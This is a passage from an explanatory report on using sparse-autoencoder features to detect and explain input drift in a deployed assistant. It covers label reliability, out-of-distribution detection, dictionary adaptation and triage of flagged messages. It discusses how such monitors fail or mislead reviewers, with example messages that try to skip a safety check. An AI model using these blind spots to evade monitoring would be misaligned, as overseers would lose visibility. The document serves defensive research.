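To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had assigned a final category by hand. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories with equal weight. A category's F1 combines the share of its features that a method finds and the share of the method's choices for that category that are right. Equal weighting keeps the two large categories from hiding failures on the rare ones, but it also makes the 11 features with a missed topic or tone count as much as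 all the well-explained ones.

| How the features were sorted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| A rule using scores and fixed thresholds, with no human decisions | 0.36 |
| One expert plus classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts plus classifiers | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's decisions by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's classifier decisions only | 0.23–0.29 |

A single expert with a classifier seems barely better than the rule, but they made different mistakes. Of the features with no coherent pattern, the rule recognised only 10% and classed 58% as well explained, while the experts' sessions recognised 67–87%. The rule found 84% of the well-explained features, compared with 55–75% in the experts' sessions. The experts' errors are usually safer for triage, because a reviewer who distrusts a good label has to read some examples, while one who trusts an empty label may accept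 a harmful shift.

The classifiers' decisions were poor, partly because the reference set contains many ambiguous features that the program had picked out for the experts. The same set inflates the figure of 0.62 for all three experts, because each of its features had been labelled by hand by at least one of them. That figure therefore measures human judgement and is little evidence about the other 16,151 features. Most of the gain from combining experts came from replacing classifier decisions with human ones. Majority voting changed only 21 labels, for a net gain of 9 correct labels.

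The reference labels are open to question. One of the researchers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, first labelled the features separately. The researcher then read the model's reasons and chose the final labels. Kim and colleagues say these labels reflect that researcher's interpretation of the categories and are not an independent ground truth. They also tested only one SAE and one set of explainers and scores.

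One expert ignored the scores, one said they had hardly any influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a decision because of them. But before looking at the examples, the third expert read the phrases that the explainers agreed on. For one feature, the phrase was "missing", and the expert found few matches and rejected the label. Later the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The expert reversed two other rejections in a similar way.

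Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first thing one reads. The other two experts, who formed their own idea from the examples first, made none. This suggests anchoring, but the experts chose their own way of working, and the reversals may have been correct, since "citation omitted" does seem to fit "missing".

### Random features can get good labels too

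An SAE might get a high label score because its training found real units of the model, or high scores might be easy to get without finding them. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions. In the first, the feature directions stay fixed at random values and the SAE learns only when each feature should fire. In the second, called "soft-frozen", each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, random weights determine when features fire, and the SAE learns only the directions.

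In a detection test of labels for 200 random features from each SAE, the trained SAE's labels averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE's averaged 0.88. The soft-frozen SAE also matched the trained one at changing a single fact in the model's output while leaving others alone, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. This suggests that a high label score isn't evidence that a feature corresponds to something the model uses.

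However, the soft-frozen SAE's directions are less random than they sound, because training can still move them toward real features. If $r$ is the starting direction and $v$ is a real feature's direction at right angles to it, training can move the SAE's direction to $0.8r + 0.6v$. Its similarity to $v$ is then 0.6, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a real feature has a similarity of 0.8 or more to any starting direction, but this rules out only close alignment.

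Tightening the limit to 0.95 allows a similarity of at most 0.31. Even then, the score for changing facts fell only to 0.68. In a comparison that did not cover labels, using a single feature to recognise a concept gave an accuracy of 0.64, against 0.72 for the trained SAE.

Where random weights determined when features fire, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on the label test, so training the encoder improves labels considerably. The trained SAEs were also significantly better than the random versions at recognising concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at changing facts in 20 of 30. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions perform equally well.

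For the wholesaler, the result matters more for the attribution shares in a report than for the changes in firing rate. A label describes when a feature fires, and a trained encoder can make a feature fire on "veterinary medicine" even if the feature's direction is partly random, so the change in firing rate would still be informative. Attribution shares also depend on the direction, so a good label doesn't make them trustworthy.

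Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had earlier randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights produced features whose labels scored about as well as those from trained networks. The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". A random network still gives different words different activations, so a feature can track a pattern in the text without reflecting anything the network has learned. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, reports second-hand that some interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the labelling procedure partly explained it. The comment concerns only Heap and colleagues'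 work.

One objection to Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion is that SAE features may be meaningful in groups even if single features are not. They tested this by letting a classifier use five features at once to recognise a concept, and the best random versions were still only 3–8% behind the trained SAEs. They add that people label and steer features one at a time, so even if groups were meaningful, that would not justify the usual practice. It would not justify a drift report with one label per line either.

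*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) bears on the dispute, though it doesn't reply to it directly. It compares the features of SAEs for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with concepts that people marked in photographs. Scores based on these annotations fell clearly when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with untrained ones or random activations, while a common score that uses no annotations hardly changed. So tests based on annotations can detect what training adds, at least for images.

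Another possibility is that some SAEs have not trained for long enough. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, in a small network that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the feature directions from different training runs kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 epochs. In Pythia-410M, with enough training, their similarity reached 4.3–4.7 times the level expected for random directions. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor sign that an SAE has trained for long enough. These results don't settle whether features that are more consistent between runs have better labels.

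Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The wholesaler could ask its SAE supplier for the label scores of a random version of the SAE, using the same language model as the scorer. A score of 0.90 for the supplier's SAE means much less if the random version gets 0.88.

### How to make labels safer to use

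Testing a label on new text is the best-supported check. Ronge and colleagues found the "coffin" problem this way, but they selected their examples, so they can't say how common such errors are. Tian and colleagues found silent features the same way. One of the DECODE experts asked for a box where they could type text and see whether a feature fires. For "medical advice", the reviewer could write ten orders about deliveries and ten statements about doses, run them through the model, and find the mistake within minutes.

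Non-activating examples can serve the same purpose if they are chosen to be close to the label's boundary. Kim et al. and Korznikov et al. used random ones, and only for scoring. Neither group tested whether showing non-activating examples to the explainer improves its labels. It seems likely to help, since an explainer shown "the usual dose is 5 mg" as a non-activating message would have had evidence against the label "medical advice".

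Using several explainers has more indirect support. Kim and colleagues split each of $N$ explainers' labels into phrases and cluster the ones with similar meanings. If a label has $p$ phrases, each gets a weight of $1/p$. The consensus score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{N - 1}\,w_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of explainers in cluster $k$ and $w_k$ is the total weight of its phrases. If two of three explainers write "medical advice" and the third writes "instructions", the score is 1/3, and the disagreement warns the reviewer. But if all three see the same unrepresentative examples and write "medical advice", the score is 1. All three DECODE experts relied on the explainers' shared phrases to understand features. The study did not compare decisions made with one explainer and with three, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

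Kim and colleagues also recommend that people look at examples before they see a label. The evidence is thin, since it consists of three reversals by one expert, but the precaution takes almost no effort. (The section on judging flagged inputs covers how to order all the evidence for a reviewer.) They suggest sending only doubtful features to a second expert, because experts disagreed mostly about borderline cases. They also suggest keeping a shared list of example features for each category so that people apply the same standard.

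A report can also withhold weak labels and show "feature 4,812" with its examples instead, but it is hard to decide which labels are weak. Scores alone let too many empty labels through, as the DECODE rule did. Scores can also be too low. Tian and colleagues read the examples for features with high sensitivity and poor label scores, and found that most looked interpretable. It makes sense to keep the feature in the report without its label, and to restore the label only after someone has tested it on new text. Testing labels for thousands of features is too much work, but the wholesaler needs to test only the labels of the twenty features on its watch list and the few at the top of each report. Nobody has tested whether reviewers reach better verdicts when a report leaves out doubtful labels.

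## Do the features still describe inputs unlike those they were trained on?

An SAE learns its dictionary from past activations, so it may have no feature for whatever is new about a shift. The new part then ends up in the reconstruction error, or the encoder represents it with old features whose labels describe something else.

So far the wholesaler's SAE has had a feature for veterinary medicine. Suppose instead that the supplier trained it only on last year's messages from pharmacists. Activations have three coordinates, and the dictionary contains "doses by body weight" with direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and "family members" with direction $(0, 1, 0)$. If the clinics' messages about dogs shift the mean activation by $(6, 0, 8)$, the SAE can reproduce only the 6. "Doses by body weight" accounts for 36% of the shift's squared length and the error for 64%, so the reviewer can at least see that the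 features leave most of the shift unexplained.

Now suppose that the shift is $(8, 6, 0)$. The two old features reproduce it with no error, in shares of 64% and 36%. The reviewer would reasonably conclude that more pharmacists are asking about doses for customers' children. So a small error doesn't prove that the labels fit, although a large one is a warning.

Training on more text should make such gaps rarer, but it can't rule them out. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that no SAE is guaranteed to find every concept a model relies on, and that an SAE's design affects which concepts it can recover. This limits the argument by Peng and colleagues that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts, because an SAE can discover a concept only if its dictionary has features for it.

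### Must the anomaly already be in the training data?

If an SAE can only describe what its training data contained, it can describe an anomaly only if that data included it. The wholesaler could therefore train an SAE on all its messages, trusted and untrusted, and then use the trusted ones to learn which features are normal. A feature that fires on the clinics' messages but never on trusted ones would be a candidate explanation. This method doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which untrusted messages are anomalous.

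This only works offline, after the untrusted messages have arrived, and it works better for messages from forty new clinics than for a single message with a hidden instruction. Learning a pattern that occurs once barely improves the SAE's training objective, so the SAE will probably not learn a separate feature for it. Oversampling the relevant data may help. In experiments described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers oversampled biology texts to get more accurate biology features. The wholesaler could oversample flagged messages, provided that another method had already flagged them.

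In the closest test, Johnston and colleagues counted features that had never been active before, which did no better than the plain Mahalanobis distance. But they had not trained their SAEs on the untrusted inputs, so the proposal itself is still untested.

Another option is to keep the old SAE and watch for inputs that it reconstructs unusually badly, as in the example with a 64% error share. This doesn't require sparsity. An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses each activation into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it, also makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs and may be easier to train. The two kinds discard different information, so which one detects anomalies better depends on the sort of anomaly the operator is worried about. Someone who already has an SAE for writing reports can use its error without training anything else, but the error alone doesn't justify training an SAE.

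An SAE trained only on normal data might also reveal an unusual combination of familiar features. In the example with no error, "doses by body weight" and "family members" may rarely have fired together before, in which case the pair counts described earlier would show the change. A more ambitious version would look at circuits, which are chains of features that influence one another across layers, and flag outputs produced by unfamiliar chains. It is unclear whether either approach would catch an input designed to look normal.

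### Sparse features as an alarm for image classifiers

The most direct evidence that SAE features can detect unfamiliar inputs comes from image classifiers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) present SAID, which detects images unlike a classifier's training data ("out-of-distribution" images). They train a separate SAE on each of several layers of a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving the classifier itself unchanged.

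For each class $c$ and layer $l$, SAID stores the average list of feature strengths $\mu_{c,l}$ over the training images. When a new image $x$ arrives, the classifier predicts a class $\hat c$, and each SAE produces a list of strengths $z_l$. The score is the cosine similarity between this list and the average for the predicted class, averaged over the set of layers $L$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat c,l}\|}$$

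SAID flags the image if the score falls below a threshold. Suppose a layer has three features, the average for "dog" is $(4, 3, 0)$, and a new image classified as a dog has strengths $(0, 3, 4)$. The similarity is $9/25 = 0.36$. Only the second feature contributes to the numerator. The third, which dogs never activate, lowers the score only by making $z_l$ longer. A list of contributions to the numerator would therefore omit the new feature, so an explanation of the score should also list features that are active on the image but absent from the class average.

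Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven other detectors on two classifiers, a vision transformer and the older ResNet-50. The results below are averages over eight image collections with unfamiliar content. The last two rows use a threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of normal images.

| | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SAID, AUROC | 0.924 | 0.896 |
| Best other detector, AUROC | 0.894 | 0.893 |
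| SAID, unfamiliar images wrongly accepted | 26.4% | 30.5% |
| Best other detector, unfamiliar images wrongly accepted | 33.9% | 29.3% |

SAID clearly leads on the vision transformer. On ResNet-50, its AUROC lead is tiny, and it wrongly accepts slightly more images than the best alternative.

The averages also combine easy and hard cases. On the vision transformer, SAID wrongly accepted 3.5% of handwritten digits but 83.8% of the images in SSB-Hard, a collection of object classes that closely resemble ImageNet's. On ResNet-50, five of the seven other detectors did better than SAID on SSB-Hard. A vet's question about a dose is similar to a pharmacist's, so the wholesaler should expect results closer to the hard case.

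SAID also had the best average AUROC on images whose objects were familiar but whose appearance had changed, such as by blur or an artistic style. Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar textures stood out most in early layers, while artistic renderings stood out most in the final layer. Adding SAEs on earlier layers improved SAID on every collection, which is a reason to base a drift report on more than one layer.

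A good part of SAID's lead probably comes from the extra layers rather than the features. When Karmacharya and colleagues also gave earlier layers to a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images, it gained even more than SAID. SAID does need less storage, because it keeps one average per class and layer instead of a large set of examples.

Good detection may also require more active features than a reviewer can easily read. In the vision transformer's SAEs, each image activated 128 of 2,048 features in the two earlier layers and 384 (19%) in the two later ones. Reading 384 features is a lot for a reviewer, but detection was worse with fewer active features.

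### Do the labels fit the unfamiliar images?

Karmacharya and colleagues then checked whether the features' labels still described the images. GPT-5.5 wrote a label for each feature from the training images that activated it most. For each of 200 normal images and 200 images from each kind of shift, GPT-5.5 then judged whether the labels of the three most active features in each layer fitted the image. For both kinds of shift, the labels fitted shifted images less often than normal ones, and the gap was larger in later layers.

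This is the misleading mixture from the wholesaler's example, observed in a real network. The images activated old features whose labels described something that wasn't in the picture. Such a feature may be responding to something its label never captured, such as a shape or colour. Or the label may correctly describe how the network processes the image, because the network treats an unknown animal as if it were a dog. In that case, a reviewer who discarded the label would lose useful information about the model.

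The same model wrote the labels and judged them, so its judgments could repeat mistakes made in the labels. It was told to reject a label only if it clearly did not describe the image, which probably raised agreement for both normal and shifted images. Karmacharya and colleagues warn that a misfit in a late layer may result from differences that arose earlier in the network. They did not test language models, which usually have no predicted class whose average could serve as the reference, so the wholesaler would have to choose its own groups, such as questions about stock, storage and doses.

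The label check is easier to transfer than the detector. The wholesaler could take the most active features on fifty trusted messages and fifty clinic messages, and ask someone to mark whether each label fits the text without telling them which group the message came from. If the labels fit 80% of the time for pharmacists but 50% for vets, the reviewer should not rely on them for the vets. This check could also expose the mixture, which a measure of reconstruction error would miss because the mixture has none.

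### Turning the dictionary towards the new data

One can also try to adapt the dictionary to the new inputs instead of warning that it no longer fits. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that activations lie mostly along a limited number of directions, and that these directions turn when the inputs change. A dictionary trained on the old inputs is then partly misaligned with the new activations.

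To measure this, they take the $r$ directions that carry the most energy in the new activations, meaning the largest average squared length. They do the same for the $r$ main directions of the SAE's decoder. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ be the matrices that project an activation onto these two subspaces, keeping only the part that lies inside. The distance between them is

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$$

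where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Lim and colleagues call $\Delta$ the faithfulness gap. They prove that it controls how much more of the new activations is lost by projecting onto the decoder's subspace than by projecting onto the best subspace of the same size:

$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \text{extra loss} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

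Here $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the energies of the new activations along their main directions, from largest to smallest. The lower bound requires $\lambda_r > \lambda_{r+1}$.

Suppose there are two coordinates, $r = 1$, the decoder's main direction is $(1, 0)$, and the new activations lie along $(0.8, 0.6)$ with an average squared length of 100. Projecting them onto $(1, 0)$ keeps 64 of that 100 and loses 36. The squared gap is 0.72, so both bounds equal $\frac{100}{2}\times 0.72 = 36$.

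The proposed repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, needs only about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new inputs. It first rotates the decoder's main directions onto those of the new data. It then uses regression to adjust the individual feature directions so that they reproduce the new activations better, with penalties for moving far from the rotated dictionary. The encoder doesn't change, so every feature still fires on the same inputs with the same strength.

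Lim and colleagues measured how much a language model's predictions changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation. The figures are changes in cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, so values near zero are good:

| New inputs | GPT-2, old SAE | GPT-2, adapted | Pythia-1.4B, old SAE | Pythia-1.4B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text newer than the model | 0.0185 | 0.0011 | 0.0216 | 0.0207 |
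| Financial filings | 0.0089 | 0.0037 | 0.0170 | 0.0098 |
| Prompts meant to cause hallucinations | 0.0406 | 0.0017 | 0.0252 | 0.0163 |

The adaptation took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, while training a new SAE on the new inputs took 39 minutes and four hours, respectively. The adaptation did at least as well as the new SAE on most measures. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, tested only with the hallucination prompts, the improvement was small, from 0.0652 to 0.0602.

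The proofs concern the projection loss, which is only loosely related to what a reviewer needs. Closing the gap completely can even make an explanation worse. In one GPT-2 experiment with a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of part of a layer from its input), Lim and colleagues applied only the rotation, which brought $\Delta$ to zero. The effect on the model's output of removing the 32 most important features then fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on their scale, so those features explained less of the model's behaviour. When they added the regression step, the effect rose to 0.96, although the gap was no longer zero.

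Refitting the decoder with the encoder frozen also can't add a missing feature. In the wholesaler's first example, "doses by body weight" fires with strength 6 on messages about dogs, and the SAE fails to reproduce the 8 along the third coordinate. The regression could change the feature's direction from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 1.33)$, which at strength 6 produces $(6, 0, 8)$ and removes the error. The reviewer would then see a shift fully explained by "doses by body weight", without the error that was the only sign of something new. The refitted decoder also has a new constant, which makes the average error on the new inputs exactly zero, whatever the features mean.

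Lim and colleagues acknowledge that features may change in meaning or effect even when their strengths stay the same. In one example, where GPT-2 should complete a prompt with "American", they compared how much three features promoted nationality words relative to other words. With identical feature strengths, the total rose from −0.55 to +1.39 after adaptation. The change is an improvement for this prompt, but it also shows that a feature can keep its number and label while its effect reverses.

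So the wholesaler should calculate the error share with the old dictionary before adapting anything. An adapted dictionary may then give better estimates of how features affect the output, but it can't improve a report based on firing rates, because those don't change.

### Training on the model's own text

An SAE may also fit badly because its training text never suited the language model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspect that when the model handles the training text poorly, the SAE learns features that reflect the text more than the model. They therefore train the SAE on about 100 million tokens that the model itself generates when prompted with only a start-of-text token.

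They compared SAEs in three ways. To measure stability, they matched features between two training runs, using the same similarity threshold as Delisle and Tan. They also counted "fake features", which fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. Finally, they trained classifiers on the features.

Training SAEs on the model's own text gave mixed results. On Pythia-2.8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, 29% of features had a match when the SAE was trained on the model's own text, compared with 13–22% when it was trained on instruction data. On Pythia-1.4B, two of the three instruction datasets did as well as the model's own text. In four of five models, both web datasets gave more stable features than the model's own text, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the greater diversity of web text. The SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer fake features in five of seven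 models and gave better classifiers in 12 of 18 comparisons.

Cho and colleagues' findings may not carry over to the wholesaler's assistant, because they did not test instruction-tuned models like the one behind it. They also did not check whether people could interpret the features, which the wholesaler would need. Text that a model writes unprompted may not resemble what a vet, or somebody trying to manipulate the assistant, will send it. Web text seems the better default, perhaps with some of the assistant's own conversations added. The fake-feature test is useful with either kind of text, because if a feature fires on random tokens, its firing on an unfamiliar message is little evidence of what the message contains.

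### A certificate that expires when the inputs change

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) offer a mathematical guarantee that an SAE still represents the model properly, in a narrow sense. They replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the language model as usual, and ask whether the result is good enough to put an informative limit on the original model's prediction loss.

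They first run calibration text through the model and collect every feature that fires into a pool $G$. On separate held-out text, they then measure three quantities. $R_G$ is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only features from the pool. $\varepsilon$ is the average difference in loss between the original activation and the full reconstruction. $\eta$ is the fraction of samples that need a feature outside the pool. The true loss $R$ of the original model then satisfies

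$$R \le R_G + \varepsilon + B\,\eta$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference in loss. Because all three quantities come from a sample, the certificate adds an allowance for sampling error.

For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 held-out samples, the terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits per token, and the allowance is 0.75. The limit is 7.92 bits. The model's measured loss is about 5.3, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 16.97. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if its limit is below the loss from uniform guessing, as it is here.

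That bar is low, since layer 20 also passes even though replacing the activation there with its reconstruction keeps the model's most likely next token the same in only 36% of cases. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 can't pass with any amount of data. Keeping only the 64 strongest features, whether or not the SAE was trained with that rule, may have put some layers at a disadvantage. In GPT-2, the layers differed much less.

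The guarantee requires independent samples from the same population the model will be used on. A certificate based on last year's messages therefore doesn't cover the clinics' messages, which are the ones the wholesaler wants assurance about. The wholesaler could draw a new sample from the clinics, but with 400 independent messages the allowance for sampling error alone would grow from 0.75 to about 3.7 bits, and messages from the same clinic aren't independent. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also exclude the meaning of individual features from their claim, so an SAE could pass even if every label were wrong.

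Their measurements of $\eta$ are more useful for triage than the certificate itself, because they show how often a "never seen before" feature turns up when nothing has shifted:

| Calibration text for Llama 3 8B | Ordinary samples that need an unseen feature |
|---|---|
| 0.28 million tokens | 24.7% |
| 0.56 million tokens | 6.7% |
| 1.12 million tokens | 1.8% |
| 2.24 million tokens | 0.3% |

If the wholesaler's 4,000 trusted messages have 100 tokens each, they contain 0.4 million tokens, which lies between the first two rows. With an SAE like this one, many ordinary messages could then activate a feature that no trusted message did. Looking for features absent from trusted data therefore requires a large trusted set, or at least a count of how often held-out trusted messages trigger the same alarm. On GPT-2, even the smallest calibration set gave a rate of only 0.6%, so each SAE needs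 its own count.

### Synthetic training data, real customers

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that SAE features worked well despite a change of data in a commercial system. The system finds names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To protect customers, the developers trained their classifiers only on synthetic messages, but the system had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

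Goodfire trained classifiers to find personal details in messages, using a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that reads each message alongside the main agent. One set of classifiers used the model's activations directly, and another used the features of an SAE for its layer 12. Between synthetic test messages and real ones, the SAE classifiers lost considerably less recall, the share of personal details found. They also outperformed the classifiers that used activations directly, and Rakuten put them into use.

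This is the developer's own account of a product built on its method, without outside replication. A conventional small model fine-tuned for the task found as many personal details as the SAE classifiers when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. Goodfire argues that classifiers on a shared model are cheaper to extend to new categories.

The result also conflicts with that of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose ordinary probes usually generalised better than SAE probes. Goodfire was surprised by this and suggests several reasons. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier studies. Goodfire's dictionary was smaller relative to the activations, so it may have split concepts across fewer features. Its classifiers judged single tokens rather than whole prompts. Many of the messages were also in Japanese, and the SAE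 classifiers had no advantage on the English messages alone.

For a drift report, it matters whether the inputs were new to the SAE or only to the classifiers built on its features. The classifiers were trained only on synthetic messages, but the SAE was trained on large collections of real web text in both languages, where names and addresses are common. So the inputs were probably similar to text the SAE was trained on, and only the classifiers had to transfer to a new kind of data. The project supports using a broadly trained SAE when labelled examples are artificial, but it offers little evidence about concepts missing from the SAE's training data.

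### When to decline to explain

Every drift report should give the unexplained share at the top, and should offer no explanation when that share is large. Nobody has established how large is too large. The wholesaler could find a baseline by comparing groups of trusted messages that differ in known ways, such as those from hospital and village pharmacies, or from January and July. If the error accounts for 10–20% of those shifts but 64% of the clinics' shift, the features are clearly explaining the clinics' shift worse than usual. The comparison needs trusted messages that the SAE was not trained on, since an SAE may fit its training data unusually well. It should also leave out the dominant direction, which can hide an error.

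The share of the mean shift can miss errors that cancel. If the SAE's error is $(0, 3)$ on half of the clinics' messages and $(0, -3)$ on the other half, the average error is zero, although the SAE reconstructs every message badly. The report should also give the typical size of the error per message, for both trusted and new messages. Some increase in error on new messages is normal, as Galichin and colleagues found when they moved from web documents to chats.

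When the report gives no explanation, it can still include the size of the shift, the messages that the SAE reconstructs worst, and a note that the listed features don't account for the change. The reviewer marks the case undecided and reads the messages, or asks a vet to read them. If the wholesaler later trains an SAE on data that includes the clinics' messages, it can rerun the comparison.

Alarming features should stay visible even when much of the shift is unexplained. Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed that an incomplete list of features can be enough to control a behaviour, so a rise in "agreement with the customer" is still a reason to escalate. But a rise in "doses by body weight" doesn't justify accepting the clinics' messages while 64% of the shift is unexplained.

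## How should a reviewer group and judge the flagged inputs?

Suppose the wholesaler's assistant handles a million messages, and 100 of them lead it to give an unsafe reply. A detector that flags 90% of those 100 and 1% of the rest would flag 10,089 messages, of which only 90, or about one in 112, are correctly flagged. At two minutes per message, a reviewer would need about 336 hours to read them.

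This is already a good detector. Its AUROC would be at least 0.89, higher than the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC on either of Johnston and colleagues' models. But for half of its alarms to be real, it could flag at most about 0.009% of harmless messages, roughly a hundredth of the rate assumed here.

Computer security teams have the same problem. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) summarises research in which large numbers of alerts, many of them unreliable or lacking context, left analysts fatigued and made their decisions worse. The wholesaler's reviewer needs to read fewer messages without missing the 90 that matter.

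### Grouping messages by shared features

One way to save reading is to group similar messages and read a few from each group. SAE features make this possible without anyone naming the groups first. Mark each feature as present or absent on each message, and write $A$ and $B$ for the sets of features present on two messages. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of features they share, divided by the number present on at least one of them:

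$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Features absent from both messages don't count toward their similarity. Otherwise any two messages would look alike, because nearly all of an SAE's features are absent from both.

Take three flagged messages:

| Message | Features present |
|---|---|
| 1. "Is 200 mg right for a 30 kg dog?" | doses, animals, body weight |
| 2. "Skip the table and confirm 200 mg for a 30 kg dog." | doses, animals, body weight, skipping a check |
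| 3. "Skip the table and confirm 10 mg for this child." | doses, children, skipping a check |

Messages 1 and 2 share three of four features, so their similarity is 0.75. Messages 2 and 3 share two of five (0.4), and messages 1 and 3 share one of five (0.2). A program that clusters the messages into two groups will put messages 1 and 2, the two about dogs, together and leave message 3, about the child's dose, by itself.

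To describe a cluster, we compare how common each feature is inside and outside it. "Animals" and "body weight" are present on both messages in the dog cluster and absent from message 3, so they head the list. "Skipping a check" is present on one of those two messages and on message 3, so it looks less typical of the cluster. The description would be something like "animal doses by body weight", and a reviewer who relied on it would accept message 2 along with message 1.

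If the reviewer keeps only the features "doses" and "skipping a check", messages 2 and 3 become identical, with a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to message 1. The program now groups the two messages that try to bypass the reference table. However, somebody had to suspect this beforehand and find the right features by their labels. It therefore makes sense to cluster twice, once with all features and once with those on the watch list.

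Message length can distort both versions. If a short message has ten features and a long one has the same ten plus thirty others, their similarity is only 0.25. Some clusters may therefore consist mainly of long messages.

### Did restricted clustering find the right groups?

Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of clustering with the same reader model and SAE they used to compare datasets. They used spectral clustering, which treats similarities as the strengths of links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak. A language model then described each cluster based on its five most distinctive features and five most central texts.

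For comparison, they clustered dense embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers that have no individual meaning. One of the two embedding models also accepted an instruction about what to group the texts by.

For the first test, Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs with known properties. The paragraphs varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they focused on the past, present or future. For each property, the researchers kept only the SAE features whose labels resembled relevant key phrases. The SAE features recovered each property more precisely than the dense embeddings, which kept grouping the paragraphs by topic.

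They then clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which had no known correct grouping. To score each cluster's description, they had a language model assign every solution to a cluster using only the descriptions, then counted how many of that cluster's original members it assigned to it. They also measured how tight each cluster was in the dense embedding, relative to a random set of texts. A score of zero means the cluster is no tighter than random, and more negative scores mean tighter clusters.

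| Method | What the clusters had in common | Accuracy of each description | Tightness in the dense embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | Subject, such as money or travel times | 0.417, 0.938, 0.981 | −16.0, −45.9, −22.4 |
| Dense embedding with an instruction to group by reasoning style | Subject | 0.515, 0.978, 0.879 | −15.0, −40.1, −21.6 |
| SAE, 500 features related to step-by-step reasoning | How the solution explains itself | 0.753, 0.548, 0.731 | −2.4, −4.2, −4.3 |

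The SAE clusters were much looser in the dense embedding, so they reflect a similarity that this embedding mostly doesn't capture. That is encouraging for the wholesaler, which cares more about how the assistant handles a dose than about which animal the dose is for. But their descriptions were less accurate, averaging 0.68 against 0.78 and 0.79. For the SAE cluster that scored 0.548, someone relying on the descriptions would put 45% of its solutions in other clusters.

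Accuracy was lower still when Jiang and colleagues grouped film summaries by how they describe the characters. The SAE's five descriptions averaged 0.40, and one of them, "a group of people uniting for a common purpose", scored only 0.17. The embedding with an instruction averaged 0.64, but it grouped the films mostly by genre instead of by how the summaries describe the characters.

The method also failed on two sets of Twitter posts with known sentiments and emotions. Jiang and colleagues found no choice of features that recovered the labels, and the general-purpose dense embeddings failed too. They suggest that an SAE with many features for sadness and few for surprise will separate kinds of sadness from each other before it separates sadness from surprise. Similarly, an SAE with fifty features for animal species and one for agreement with the customer may group the clinics' messages by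 species rather than by agreement. Models trained for sentiment or emotion do well on this task, which is another reason to use a probe when the distinction is known in advance.

### What thirty harmless messages prove

Giving a whole cluster one verdict after reading a few of its messages can miss unsafe ones. If a fraction $p$ of a cluster is unsafe, the chance that 30 randomly chosen messages are all harmless is $(1-p)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 9.5%. So if all 30 are harmless, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 10% of the cluster is unsafe.

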